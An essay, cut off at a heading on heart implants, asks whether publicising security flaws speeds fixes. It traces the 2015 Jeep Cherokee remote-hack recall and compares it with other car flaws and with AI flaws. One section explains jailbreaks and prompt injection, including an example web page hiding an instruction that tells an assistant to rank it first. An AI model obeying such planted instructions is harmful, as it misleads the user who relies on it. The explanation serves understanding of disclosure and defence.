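# Does publicising a security flaw make AI developers fix it faster? The 2015 Jeep Cherokee recall compared with disclosed flaws in AI systems

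## What counts as publicising a flaw, and what counts as fixing it

Anyone who finds a security flaw in a product has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them, and when. Security researchers have argued about this for decades. Some think publicity forces companies to fix flaws they would otherwise leave alone, while others think it helps attackers before users can protect themselves. The Jeep Cherokee recall seems to support the first view. In July 2015, two researchers showed a reporter that they could take over his car remotely, and within days Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Researchers now publish flaws in AI systems too, and some hope for the same effect.

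Whether publicising a security flaw makes AI developers fix it faster depends on how four terms are defined. "Publicising" can mean anything from a one-line notice that a report exists to a stunt staged for the press. "Fixing" can mean adding a filter that blocks a single phrase, or getting a repair to every customer. "Faster" requires a start date, an end date and a comparison. "Flaw" covers two kinds of AI failure that developers tend to handle quite differently.

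### Telling the maker and telling everyone

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness in a product that lets someone make it do what its maker or user did not intend. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated reports of such weaknesses since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a vulnerability more formally, as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Because the policy can be implicit, a weakness that lets a stranger steer a car counts as a vulnerability even if the manufacturer never wrote a rule against it.

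Full disclosure means publishing all the details at once, whether or not a fix exists. Some finders who choose it give the maker no warning. They reason, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* explains, that customers learn how exposed they are and can demand action, and that other researchers can check the finding. Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker privately first and publishing later, usually after a fix or an agreed date. According to *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), this is now the de facto practice, and nearly every version gives the maker a fixed period before publication.

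The end of that period is the publication deadline. The best documented one belongs to Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software. Under its *90+30 policy*, if the maker ships a fix within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes them on day 90, unless the maker can promise a fix within another fortnight. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers already exploit. CERT/CC aims for 45 days and allows some negotiation.

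The threat of publication can prompt a maker to fix a flaw before anything is published. Project Zero tells makers in each report that it will make the report public at a deadline if users have no fix by then. Google Project Zero (2019), a page the team keeps up to date, records that by late July 2025, 2,131 flaws had gone through this process and the team had published 95 of them with no patch available. Makers fixed the other 95.5% in time. Only the prospect of publication could have hurried those fixes, because the details came out afterwards. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a sample of 312 software flaws, with the fix preceding disclosure in about 86% of cases and disclosure coming first in about 6%. Counting only the repairs that follow publication would therefore leave out most repairs and give an unrepresentative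 sample.

The 95.5% doesn't by itself show that the threat works, because some makers would have finished within 90 days anyway. Google Project Zero says its researchers had previously let makers choose the date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. This suggests that the threat helps, but it is a team's account of its own policy, and much else about the software industry changed over the same years. The threat also depends on flaws actually being published, since makers would have less reason to believe the notice without those 95 publications.

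Publicity also varies in how much it reveals. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced for Project Zero, the team publicly names the company that received the report, the product affected and the date the deadline expires, all within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. A staged demonstration, by which I mean a planned public showing of a flaw's effect that non-experts can follow, may reveal just as little about the method and still reach a very large audience.

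The Jeep drive was a demonstration. The closest evidence on why that might matter concerns flaws with catchy names, such as Heartbleed. CERT/CC's *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* observes that a name doesn't make a flaw technically more dangerous, but that the attention can force makers to reorder their priorities. A demonstration plausibly works the same way. A company's executives probably worry more about the size of the audience than about the technical detail that helps attackers.

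### What the maker does about it

Suppose a home thermostat obeys commands from anyone on the internet, and a researcher reports that strangers can switch off the heating. The maker could ship a mitigation, such as new settings that turn remote access off by default, which makes the flaw harder to use but leaves its cause in place. It could also fix that one case by having the thermostat reject the "off" command from strangers, who could still set the temperature to 35 degrees. A fix for the whole class of flaws would make the thermostat check the sender of every command.

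Publicity could easily lead a developer to block only the published attack, because that is the one everybody will try. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the specific attack that someone happened to find. In a complaint quoted by CERT/CC, the US Federal Trade Commission similarly faulted the electronics company ASUS for failing to look for other instances of the flaws that outsiders reported. Haste is also risky. Google Project Zero has seen first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw, and Microsoft objected to disclosure deadlines by arguing that faster is not always better, as reported in eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*.

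Even a complete fix protects nobody until it runs on the products in use. Release is when the maker makes a fix available for a product, and deployment is when the fix is installed on each instance of that product. CERT/CC uses cars to explain the difference between the two. A make and model is a product, and the particular car in somebody's drive is an instance of it. Willis writes that, for the user, a flaw is fixed only after they download and install the update. They may have to wait for that update, because a chip company may finish its fix months before the phone companies that buy its chips pass it on.

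Reaching the individual machines that have a flaw is a separate job, and the results are often discouraging. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews campaigns in which researchers wrote to the operators of machines with known weaknesses. In one from 2016, at most 18% of the problems were mitigated.

A recall is a legal tool for deploying a fix. Safety law requires the maker to notify owners and remedy the defect free of charge, and for a vehicle the remedy may be a software update. Announcing a recall only begins deployment, so every affected car may still be unrepaired that day.

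### Four dates

Comparing how quickly flaws are fixed requires four dates: when the maker learns of the flaw, when it releases a fix, when the flaw becomes public, and when the fix is deployed. These dates follow the model in CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, except that they include when a fix is released rather than when it is ready, because outsiders can usually see only the release.

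The order in which a fix is released, announced and deployed depends on how the product reaches its users. Owners of installed software normally have to hear about a fix before they can apply it, so public awareness comes before deployment. A company that hosts its own service can deploy a fix without announcing it. A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is a hosted service, so a fix may be released and deployed on the same day. A model that people download and run themselves is more like the Jeep, because users normally have to install the fix themselves.

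Deployment is also gradual, so its "date" has to be the day the fix reaches a chosen share of devices. In an invented example, that share is nine in ten thermostats, and the maker receives two similar reports, one of which stays private until after the fix.

| Event | Private report | Publicised flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Maker learns of the flaw | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Maker releases a fix | Day 80 | Day 20 |
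| Flaw becomes public | Day 110 | Day 10 |
| Nine in ten thermostats run the fix | Day 120 | Day 200 |

After the private report, the maker puts the fix into its regular update, which installs itself. After the publicity, it releases an emergency update that owners must install by hand, and many don't. Publicity brings the release forward by 60 days but delays deployment by 80, so whether it makes the fix faster depends on which row of the table is used. The flaw is also public for 190 days before nine in ten thermostats have the fix, compared with 10 days in the private case. In real cases, publicity could instead speed up deployment, since news coverage may prompt owners to install an update they would have ignored.

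Public records rarely contain all the dates needed to measure how quickly a flaw was fixed. For *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) searched open, machine-readable records for 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% of the flaws and a dated fix for 15.7%. They found no date on which the maker received a report for any of them, so nobody can calculate the time from report to fix using those records. Information about when fixes reach users is almost as scarce. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* has a column for the first user device known to have received each fix, and on 3 November 2026 most of its entries read "Unknown".

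### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People also often conflate two kinds of flaw in AI systems. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask who attacks and who gets hurt.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a developer might train a model to decline requests for insulting poems about living people, and a user might get one anyway by presenting the request as part of a story. The user is the attacker and gets what they wanted. Any harm would fall on the poem's subject, and perhaps on the developer's reputation.

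In a prompt injection, someone makes an AI system act against its user's interest by hiding instructions in material the system reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to compare three restaurants, one of which has a web page containing an instruction, invisible to human visitors, to rank it first. That restaurant is the attacker, and the user, who did nothing unusual, has no reason to suspect the answer. If the assistant can also send emails or spend money, an injection can do more serious harm.

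The usage of "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" is not settled. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works. In an injection, the attacker's text overrides instructions from an application or a user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. This definition includes a customer persuading a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) calls such cases direct injection, and uses "indirect" for instructions planted in web pages, emails or documents. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that OWASP, which publishes security guidance, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The two can also combine, because an injection that hijacks an assistant may lead it into unsafe actions, according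 to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

The indirect kind is more useful for a comparison with cars, because the reporter in the Jeep was exposed to an outsider's interference, much like the user with the restaurants. A jailbreaker is more like an owner who disables the speed limiter on their own car.

The difference affects how developers respond. A prompt injection looks like an ordinary security flaw, with an outside attacker and an innocent victim, while many developers treat a jailbreak as a content issue. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors. Few mentioned AI flaws, but where policies took a position, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection and 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks. A developer that does not class something as a security flaw may open no case and announce no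 fix. Publicity might then change how the model behaves with hardly any of the four dates being recorded.

### Faster than what?

A quick repair after a news story is weak evidence by itself that publicity sped up the repair. CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Histories* shows why a baseline matters. In its model, chance alone decides which possible event comes next, yet the public learns of a flaw before anyone observes attacks in 67% of cases, so a maker that only matched that rate would have shown no skill. The right baseline for repair times is what the same maker would have done about the same flaw if the researcher had reported it privately, set no deadline and published nothing.

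Nobody can observe how quickly a publicised flaw would have been fixed without the publicity, and the obvious substitutes are misleading. Severe flaws attract both journalists and engineers, so publicised flaws might get fixed faster even if publicity had no effect. A researcher who coordinates with the maker may hold the story until a fix is almost ready, which makes months of private work look like a few days' response to the press. Comparing publicised and unpublicised flaws at the same company may overstate the benefit, because the company may fix the publicised flaws sooner by delaying work on the others. Google Project Zero understands that some makers have prioritised its reports over others that carry no deadline.

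The question is therefore whether publicity, or the threat of it, led the maker to fix the flaw sooner than it would have after a private report alone.

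## The Jeep Cherokee case from first report to completed recall

When the story of the remotely controlled Jeep appeared on 21 July 2015, Fiat Chrysler had known about the flaw for eighteen months and had released a fix five days earlier. The article therefore can't be the reason a fix existed, but it could have affected how many cars got the fix and how soon.

The fullest record of the case is a chronology that FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The company submitted its own chronology on the day it agreed to a recall that it believed the law did not require, and other records conflict with this account in a few places.

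### Eighteen months of private knowledge

In January 2014 a contractor tested the security of the company's Uconnect radios by trying to break into them. Uconnect is a touchscreen unit that handles navigation, music and phone calls, and in these cars it connected to the internet through Sprint's mobile network. Two models of the radio had a communications port open by mistake and accepted commands without checking who sent them. Their firewall also let outside devices in by default. According to ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, a US government security advisory, the radio had direct access to the vehicle's controls, including the brakes and steering.

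The radio's supplier, Harman, started work on improvements straight away. In July 2014 the factories began building 2015 models with the port closed and a better firewall, and further changes against short-range attacks followed in January and July 2015. But the chronology lists no update for the 2013 and 2014 cars already on the road until July 2015, a year after the factories began closing the port on new ones.

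Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, who ran vehicle security research at a consulting firm, found the flaw independently of the contractor. Accounts differ on when they first told the company. In Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, Miller dates the first contact to October 2014, which is consistent with ICS-CERT's count of nearly nine months of coordination. According to *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* (Levin, 2015), a company blog post mentioned contact over the past year, which may just be a round figure. By either account, the contractor had found the open port at least six months before the researchers contacted the company.

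The researchers say they told the company in March 2015 that they could send commands from the radio to the rest of the car, and that they would present the work in August. In May, they say, they added that they could reach the radio over the mobile network as well as over Wi-Fi. An attacker could therefore target cars anywhere in the country, not only those parked nearby.

Fiat Chrysler first told NHTSA about the flaw on 15 July, three weeks before the researchers were due to speak at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. In a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, the company said it contacted the regulator after the researchers told it about the talk. The conference date seems to have acted as a publication deadline, much like the 90 days Project Zero gives software makers.

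A more innocent explanation for the timing is that the engineers may have finished the fix only in July 2015. The last of the factory changes arrived that month, and the company bundled all of them into one update for the older cars. That would explain when the complete update came, but a year earlier the company could already have sent owners the change that closed the port, and the chronology doesn't explain why it didn't.

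### The drive in St Louis

Miller and Valasek had already tried to alarm carmakers in 2013 by describing how they took control of a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape with a laptop plugged into each car's data port. Miller told Scientific American that manufacturers dismissed the work because it required physical access, so "we figured we'd have to show them you can do it remotely".

Andy Greenberg, a writer for Wired, agreed to be the driver, and described the experience to PBS News Hour the day after his article came out. He drove a 2014 Jeep Cherokee onto a highway in St Louis without knowing what the researchers would do. From miles away, they turned the air vents up to full, played loud music that he couldn't turn down, switched on the wipers and sprayed washer fluid. Then they cut the transmission, and the Jeep slowed to a halt while cars and lorries went past. Greenberg conceded that a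 closed course might have been wiser. The researchers also disabled the brakes as he was parking in front of a ditch, and the Jeep ended up in it.

The researchers had less control than a viewer might have assumed. According to *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a joint FBI and NHTSA notice, they could disable the brakes or interfere with the steering only at about 5 to 10 miles per hour, but they could access the door locks, indicators, radio and satellite navigation at any speed. PBS News Hour adds that the steering attack worked only in reverse. Losing power on a highway is still dangerous, and anyone could understand that danger without technical knowledge.

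The audience saw what the flaw allowed but learned little about how to exploit it. Miller and Valasek held back their paper and code until the August conferences. Greenberg said that they would publish enough for other researchers to check the work, but not enough for anyone to copy the attack easily. Fiat Chrysler still objected, and its spokesman told Bloomberg that the company opposed "irresponsible disclosure" of instructions that could help criminals. NHTSA (2015) later dated the release of the details to 10 August. By then, according to ICS-CERT, the researchers had tested the company's update and confirmed that it worked. The case was therefore a coordinated disclosure with a staged demonstration near the end.

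### Ten days in July

Most of the dates in the table below come from the company's chronology. The entry for 20 July and NHTSA's step on 24 July come from NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the notice that opened the agency's check of the recall.

| Date (2015) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July | A company committee approves free updates, with an e-mail and a letter to owners |
| 15 July | Fiat Chrysler tells NHTSA about the flaw and its plan |
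| 16 July | Fiat Chrysler releases the update, for owners to download or dealers to install |
| 17 July | Fiat Chrysler gives NHTSA technical details in a second call |
| 20 July | NHTSA receives the researchers' report |
| 21 July | Wired publishes its article, and NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 22 July | Sprint tests a block on remote access in one market |
| 23 July | Sprint applies the block nationwide, and Fiat Chrysler files the recall |
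| 24 July | Fiat Chrysler announces the recall, and NHTSA opens its check |

A week before the magazine article appeared, the company had already decided to write to every affected owner it knew of, explaining why the update mattered and how to install it. The common account, in which the article forced a careless company to write to its customers, is therefore partly wrong. But three other things changed after 21 July.

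The biggest change was in the number of cars. On 22 July the company was still saying that the problem affected 2013 and 2014 models plus some 2015 Chrysler 200s (Los Angeles Times, 2015). Two days later the recall also covered 2015 Jeeps, Rams, Dodges and Chryslers. Bloomberg, in a report carried by Carrier Management (2015), put the increase at about a million vehicles, which implies that the original plan covered roughly 400,000. The company had been changing its 2015 models on the production line since the previous summer and may have thought that this was enough, but the recall included every 2015 vehicle of the listed models built with these radios before 23 July.

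The second change was in how the company presented the update. On 16 July FCA US (2015) had announced it as an improvement to electronic security with "communications system enhancements". According to Levin, the notice to owners did not mention that anyone had controlled a Jeep remotely, and Greenberg told PBS News Hour that the company had released the patch "very quietly", so an owner could reasonably have ignored it. The recall added an official safety warning to the same software and required Fiat Chrysler to post each owner a USB drive and report its progress to NHTSA every quarter. In a blog post on 24 July, *Unhacking the hack* (2015), FCA US said that a recall would "maximize awareness of the software's availability and expedite its proliferation". The company itself therefore expected a recall to update more cars, and sooner, than its own programme would have.

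Some of the company's staff hadn't heard of the update. Records that the company later gave to NHTSA include two calls from dealers on the morning of 22 July, after customers had seen the news. The technical helpline told a dealer in Missouri asking about a 2014 Cherokee that there were currently no updates. It told a dealer in New York with a 2015 model that the company was working on an update and there was nothing to do for now. The second answer may have been accurate, since the company's plan had left out most 2015 cars. But the first came six days after the company had released an update for 2014 Cherokees.

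The third change was Sprint's block, which stopped outsiders from reaching the radios over the mobile network and required nothing of owners. It was a mitigation, because the software in each car stayed vulnerable until somebody updated it. It was also by far the fastest protection, covering the whole country within two days of the article. (The company's recall report dates the block to 22 July, but its chronology and press statement both give 23 July for the national rollout.) The chronology doesn't record when Sprint started work on it. The company describes the plan approved on 14 July as consisting of updates and letters, which suggests that the block was thought of, or at least prioritised, later. If so, two days of publicity led to a block that had not been put in place during the eighteen months when the flaw was known only privately.

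It's harder to say what made NHTSA ask for a recall. The agency made the request on the day Wired published its article, but it had received the researchers' report the day before and the company's technical details on 17 July, so it had new reasons to act even without the article. NHTSA was also already pursuing Fiat Chrysler over its handling of other recalls, and days later the company agreed to a $105 million penalty for that conduct.

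The FBI notice gives three reasons why NHTSA saw an unreasonable risk to safety: an attacker could control critical systems, the number of cars was huge, and an attack was likely because the researchers were about to publish most of their work. The notice doesn't list the article as a reason. The third reason is awkward for supporters of disclosure, because the planned publication helped bring about the recall partly by making an attack more likely.

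### "An abundance of caution"

Fiat Chrysler never accepted that its cars had a defect. On 23 July the committee that had approved the updates decided that the flaw did not meet the legal definition of a defect, but that the company would carry out a recall anyway, in cooperation with NHTSA and "as an abundance of caution". Admitting a defect could have had legal consequences, because US law gives a carmaker about five working days to report a safety defect after finding it, and the company had waited eighteen months. Senator Edward Markey publicly asked why the recall had taken nine months, apparently counting from the researchers' first contact rather than the contractor's test.

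In its recall report, available in a later version as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the company wrote that the attack had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. In the report's chronology, it said it knew of no complaints, warranty claims, accidents or injuries connected to the flaw, and of no real attack on any of its vehicles. It also said that Sprint had removed the long-range risk by the time of filing, leaving a risk only within about 30 metres for the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi hotspot.

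Some of these arguments are stronger than others. The attack was certainly difficult, and it took two very capable people many months, but they needed a car of their own only to develop it. According to the FBI notice, someone with the same code could then have reached an unaltered vehicle from anywhere on the carrier's national network. The absence of complaints is weak evidence against a defect, because complaint records are good at revealing parts that wear out or break at random, whereas a flaw of this kind may cause no trouble until someone decides to use it. Sprint's block could reduce the risk from 23 July onwards, but it has no bearing on whether the cars were defective before then.

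The company also said that it hadn't understood the danger until very late. Its spokesman Eric Mayne told Bloomberg that before July "the precise means of the demonstrated manipulation was not known". This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' account, in which the company knew by May that they could reach the radio over the mobile network and send commands onward to the car. Mayne's statement may be literally true if "precise means" refers to the full method, which the researchers set out in a paper they shared in July. But the company didn't need the full method to close the port, and it had already been closing it on new cars for a year.

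NHTSA took the opposite view of the risk and referred in its notices to a "software security defect condition". But Fiat Chrysler agreed to a voluntary recall, so nobody had to settle whether a security flaw that no criminal has used legally counts as a defect. NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, still said the recall set "an important precedent" for how the agency and the industry would respond to such flaws.

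### How long the repair took

The company's reports to the regulator give a public count of the cars fixed. The figures below come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

| Report submitted | Vehicles remedied | Vehicles recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 1,416,376 | 37.9% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 1,416,376 | 68.3% |
| April 2016 | 1,058,533 | 1,416,709 | 74.7% |
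| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 1,416,709 | 80.1% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 1,416,709 | 96.0% |
| January 2017 | 1,391,145 | 1,416,709 | 98.2% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 1,416,832 | 98.6% |

The final share is impressive, though NHTSA's term "remedied" is slightly broader than "updated". It also includes vehicles that a dealer inspected and found not to need the remedy, and vehicles returned to inventory. About 19,000 vehicles were still outstanding in July 2017. The company couldn't deliver notices for 2,770 vehicles, and another 2,117 had been scrapped or stolen or had left the country.

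Progress was much less impressive at the start. The first report, for the third quarter of 2015, shows almost 880,000 vehicles still without the remedy. Repairs then slowed through the first half of 2016, when each quarterly report added fewer than 100,000 vehicles, but the October 2016 report added 225,000. The figures come with no explanation for the jump. Notices to owners continued until June 2017, so repeated reminders may have contributed.

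If deployment means that nine in ten cars are fixed, as in the thermostat example, the company reached it between the reports of July and October 2016. The company had announced the recall on 24 July 2015, three days after the article, but deployment took at least a year from the article. That is not much less than the eighteen months between the contractor's test and the release of the update.

The researchers published details of the attack on 10 August, and Fiat Chrysler began notifying owners of the recall on 25 August. For at least two weeks, the method was available to anyone while most of the 1.4 million cars still ran the old software. Attackers couldn't use it remotely because Sprint had blocked access through its network. If software updates had been the only protection, publication would have exposed hundreds of thousands of drivers.

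No one knows how many owners would have installed the update without a recall. Levin asked the company how many had received it by 23 July, but its head of communications declined to say. Publicity may also have helped, because owners who had watched a Jeep lose power on the news had a good reason to open the envelope. This effect can't be separated out in the recall figures. One owner wrote to the company on 22 July, after reading about the flaw in the Washington Post, to say that he feared for his family's safety. The company replied a week later, telling him about the recall and that his dealer could install the update.

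### Checking the remedy and the supplier

A company that fixes a flaw under public pressure has some incentive to define the problem narrowly. One day after the company filed the recall, NHTSA began checking whether it included every affected car, whether the update worked, and whether the recalled cars had other security flaws. In a September letter, NHTSA (2015) demanded every penetration test report on the vehicles, including those from before the recall, and an account of how the company detected attacks. It gave the company until 6 November to answer and warned of daily fines if it didn't.

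On 3 August Fiat Chrysler confirmed that some 2015 Jeep Renegades had the same weakness, according to a second chronology from FCA US (2015). It filed another recall on 11 August, for 7,810 vehicles. When the company announced that recall in September, more than half of the vehicles were still with dealers, who would update them before selling them. The company hadn't known in July that these cars were affected, but Sprint's block had covered them anyway. Blocking a whole route of attack can protect products that nobody has yet identified as vulnerable, which updating vehicles one by one can't do.

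In its closing summary, reproduced in *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*, NHTSA says that the steps taken by Sprint and Fiat Chrysler appear to have eliminated the vulnerabilities. Outside testers had looked for other vulnerabilities, and Sprint or Fiat Chrysler had dealt with those the testers found. NHTSA also says that a block on the short-range weaknesses was in place by 27 July, but doesn't explain how it worked. If that is right, the cars waiting for an update during the following year were in less danger than the completion figures suggest.

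The agency also looked for victims and found 30 reports from owners who believed that a hacker had, or might have, caused a theft or strange behaviour in their vehicle. It could not confirm hacking in any of them. Twenty-six of the 30 came after the Wired article. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning, three described a stalled engine and one described sudden acceleration. The article evidently led people to blame hackers for ordinary faults, but 26 mistaken or unprovable reports from the owners of 1.4 million vehicles are a minor drawback.

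The radio's supplier, Harman, also sold radios to several other carmakers, and on 29 July NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether their vehicles had the same problem. Rosekind told reporters that much of the agency's work was now "trying to find out how broad the vulnerability could be", according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA's Rosekind*. Harman's chief executive, Dinesh Paliwal, said that the weakness was unique to Fiat Chrysler because each carmaker adapts the radios for its own vehicles. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the regulator came to agree with him. Fortune (2016) reported that NHTSA closed the inquiry on 4 January 2016 after finding that the units Harman supplied to other manufacturers had a different security design and that those carmakers' protections were adequate to keep attackers out.

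## Whether publicity caused the recall: other flaws in cars and medical devices

Several things could explain why the Jeep recall came so quickly. The researchers named the maker and frightened the public, but the attack also worked from a distance, a software update was ready, and the regulator asked for a recall. Other flaws in cars and medical devices shared only some of these features, so comparing them with the Jeep's flaw gives a rough test of how much the publicity mattered.

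### General Motors

Five years before the Jeep drive, a team from two American universities remotely took over a 2009 Chevrolet Impala through OnStar, the communications system that General Motors (GM) builds into its cars. Wired reported in September 2015 that they could control almost everything except the steering. In spring 2010 they privately told GM and NHTSA, but gave their code only to GM. They described the attack in two academic papers without naming the car.

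GM took nearly five years to protect those cars fully. NHTSA had known about the flaw since 2010, but no recall followed, so a regulator's knowledge was evidently not enough to cause one. The agency may not have seen dealing with such flaws as its job. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that NHTSA had taken steps on vehicle cybersecurity but had not determined its role.

GM tried to fix the problem in 2011 by having Verizon, its mobile carrier, stop the OnStar units from connecting to servers that GM hadn't approved, much as Sprint later blocked access to the Jeeps. But the block failed about once every 10 or 12 times the researchers restarted their Impala. They warned GM, which adjusted the block, and in 2012 they took over the car again for a television documentary. NHTSA checked the Jeep remedy, but only the researchers who found the GM flaw are known to have tested GM's block.

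The delay may have had more to do with GM's abilities than with secrecy. The researchers believed each car would have to go to a dealer for new software, and Jeff Massimilla, GM's head of product cybersecurity, told Wired that the company wasn't organised to handle the problem in 2010. Stefan Savage, who led one of the two university teams, also blames an unprepared industry rather than negligence. He isn't neutral, because he had chosen not to name the car publicly, but he had little reason to flatter GM.

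Yet in November 2014, GM began silently sending new software over the mobile network to millions of those same cars, although Massimilla concedes that the system wasn't really designed for this. The company might have found this workaround years earlier if it had felt more pressure to look for one.

GM was under more pressure by late 2014. emptywheel's *Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA* (2015) points out that GM was then in the middle of recalls over faulty ignitions, which it had also been slow to fix, and argues that the company knew its Impala would appear on the television programme 60 Minutes. The researchers filmed the Impala demonstration in late 2014 with tape over the car's logos, and a car blog identified the model after the broadcast in February 2015. A GM spokeswoman then told Fox News that the company had found a solution, but couldn't confirm whether it had updated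 the software. The coming broadcast may have partly prompted the update that finally worked, so GM's slow response doesn't clearly show what happens without publicity.

The 2012 documentary had also shown the attack on a disguised car, and the full fix came more than two years later. This suggests that a demonstration puts less pressure on a carmaker if viewers don't know who made the car. Miller seems to have drawn a similar lesson. He told Wired that he and Valasek chose a "big to-do" partly because the academics' work hadn't had the impact they wanted. Savage still thinks that publicity in 2010 might have done more harm than good, since criminals could have rebuilt the attack while GM had no defence. But he said he might choose differently now, and in August 2015 his team named every company affected by its next car-hacking project.

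### The wired attacks of 2013

Miller and Valasek had earlier published work on a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape, naming both makers and including instructions. KALW (2013) reported that the work had caught the attention of millions, with coverage in Forbes and on the Today show. There is no sign that either company recalled a car as a result.

Both companies dismissed the work because it needed physical access. Malwarebytes' *More on Subverting Automotive Computing Systems* quotes Ford's statement, which called the attack a "highly aggressive direct physical manipulation of one vehicle" that posed no risk to customers. In *Hackers Reveal Nasty New Car Attacks* (2013), Toyota's safety manager said that Toyota and the rest of the industry concentrated on preventing wireless attacks, and that Toyota's systems were "robust and secure".

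This objection to wired attacks was reasonable, because someone who can plug a laptop into a car could also damage the brakes by hand. But the university researchers had already addressed it. They too had regarded attacks that need physical access as unrealistic, and in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get in remotely. By 2013, the public had seen a remote attack on an unnamed car and a wired attack on two named ones. Carmakers could dismiss the wired attack as unrealistic and the remote one as another manufacturer's problem. Fiat Chrysler could use neither excuse after the Jeep drive, which was a remote attack on a named car.

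Another possible reason publicity didn't lead to a recall in 2013 is that there was no obvious repair to demand. Miller and Valasek had plugged into a port that mechanics use, so a carmaker couldn't simply close it, whereas Fiat Chrysler could close the open port in its radios.

### BMW and the OnStar phone app

BMW fixed a flaw in 2.2 million cars before the public heard about it. ADAC, a German motoring club, had hired an expert to find out what data the cars sent to BMW, and the expert found security flaws, including one that let a stranger unlock the doors by phone. ADAC's *BMW Connected Drive security loopholes* (2015) says the club held back its findings until BMW had closed the gap, to avoid helping thieves.

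The club discovered the flaw in the summer of 2014, according to MyBroadband's *BMW fixes ConnectedDrive security flaw* (2015). BMW was building cars without it by 9 December and expected to have repaired most of the older ones by 31 January 2015. A private report can therefore lead to a repair in about half a year, even for a very large number of cars. This repair was easy, though, because BMW could reach the cars through their own mobile connection and switch on a form of encryption that some of the cars' other online services already used, according to El-Sherif's *BMW Group ConnectedDrive increases data security*. BMW must also have expected a consumer organisation to publish eventually, so there was some threat of publicity.

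ADAC called the update the first "digital recall", but no regulator ordered it. BMW says it informed the German vehicle authority. The update couldn't reach cars that had been in underground car parks or had a disconnected battery, and owners couldn't see whether their car had received it, so ADAC advised them to phone BMW or ask a dealer. Publicity came too late to speed up BMW's work on the fix, but it could still help find the cars the update had missed.

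GM responded much faster to its second OnStar flaw, in 2015. On 30 July, a week after the Jeep recall, the security researcher Samy Kamkar published a video in which he intercepted messages from GM's phone app and used them to locate, unlock and start cars. He couldn't drive them away. GM changed its servers within hours of the news story, but part of the work may have been finished before the video appeared. Digital Trends notes that Kamkar had told GM beforehand, and *GM says its cars are protected against the OnStar hack* puts his private report days earlier.

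The server change was also incomplete. Korosec (2015), in *White hat hacker*, reported that Kamkar said a vulnerability remained and advised people not to open the app until GM updated it. iPhone users had to install a new version. Massimilla later told Wired that GM had released it within two days of learning about the iPhone problem. Even so, GM fixed this flaw in days, while the other took nearly five years. In 2015 the researcher named the company, but GM also had a security team and could fix much of the problem on its own servers, so the contrast doesn't show how much the naming contributed.

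### Volkswagen goes to court

In 2012 three researchers found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip that stops a car from starting unless the right key is nearby. Volkswagen, Fiat, Honda, Volvo and other carmakers used it. The researchers told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012 and planned to publish the following August. Volkswagen learned about the paper only in May 2013, and the next month it persuaded the English High Court to forbid publication of key sections. The researchers withdrew the paper. *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair* (King and Henderson, 2015) announced its release two years later.

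During that time the flaw was only partly fixed. A passage from the paper, quoted in SOLV (2015), mentions measures against some attacks on badly configured chips. The rest of the problem was in the hardware. Gardner Web's *Researchers reveal security flaw in widely used keyless entry system* reports that, in the researchers' view, no software patch could fix it and carmakers would have to replace parts, including the key fobs.

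This case suggests that a publication deadline doesn't always speed up a repair. Volkswagen faced an expensive repair and found it easier to fight the paper. The eventual publication doesn't seem to have produced a recall either, even though electronic car theft was already common. Matthews (2015), in *Volkswagen spent years hiding this huge security flaw*, quotes a Bloomberg report that it accounted for 42% of stolen vehicles in London, a figure that covers attacks on electronic locks and immobilisers in general. The Jeep flaw led to a recall within days although, as far as is known, nobody had used it to harm anyone. The likely reasons for the difference are that stealing a parked car puts nobody's life at risk and that Fiat Chrysler's remedy was cheap.

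### St Jude's heart implants

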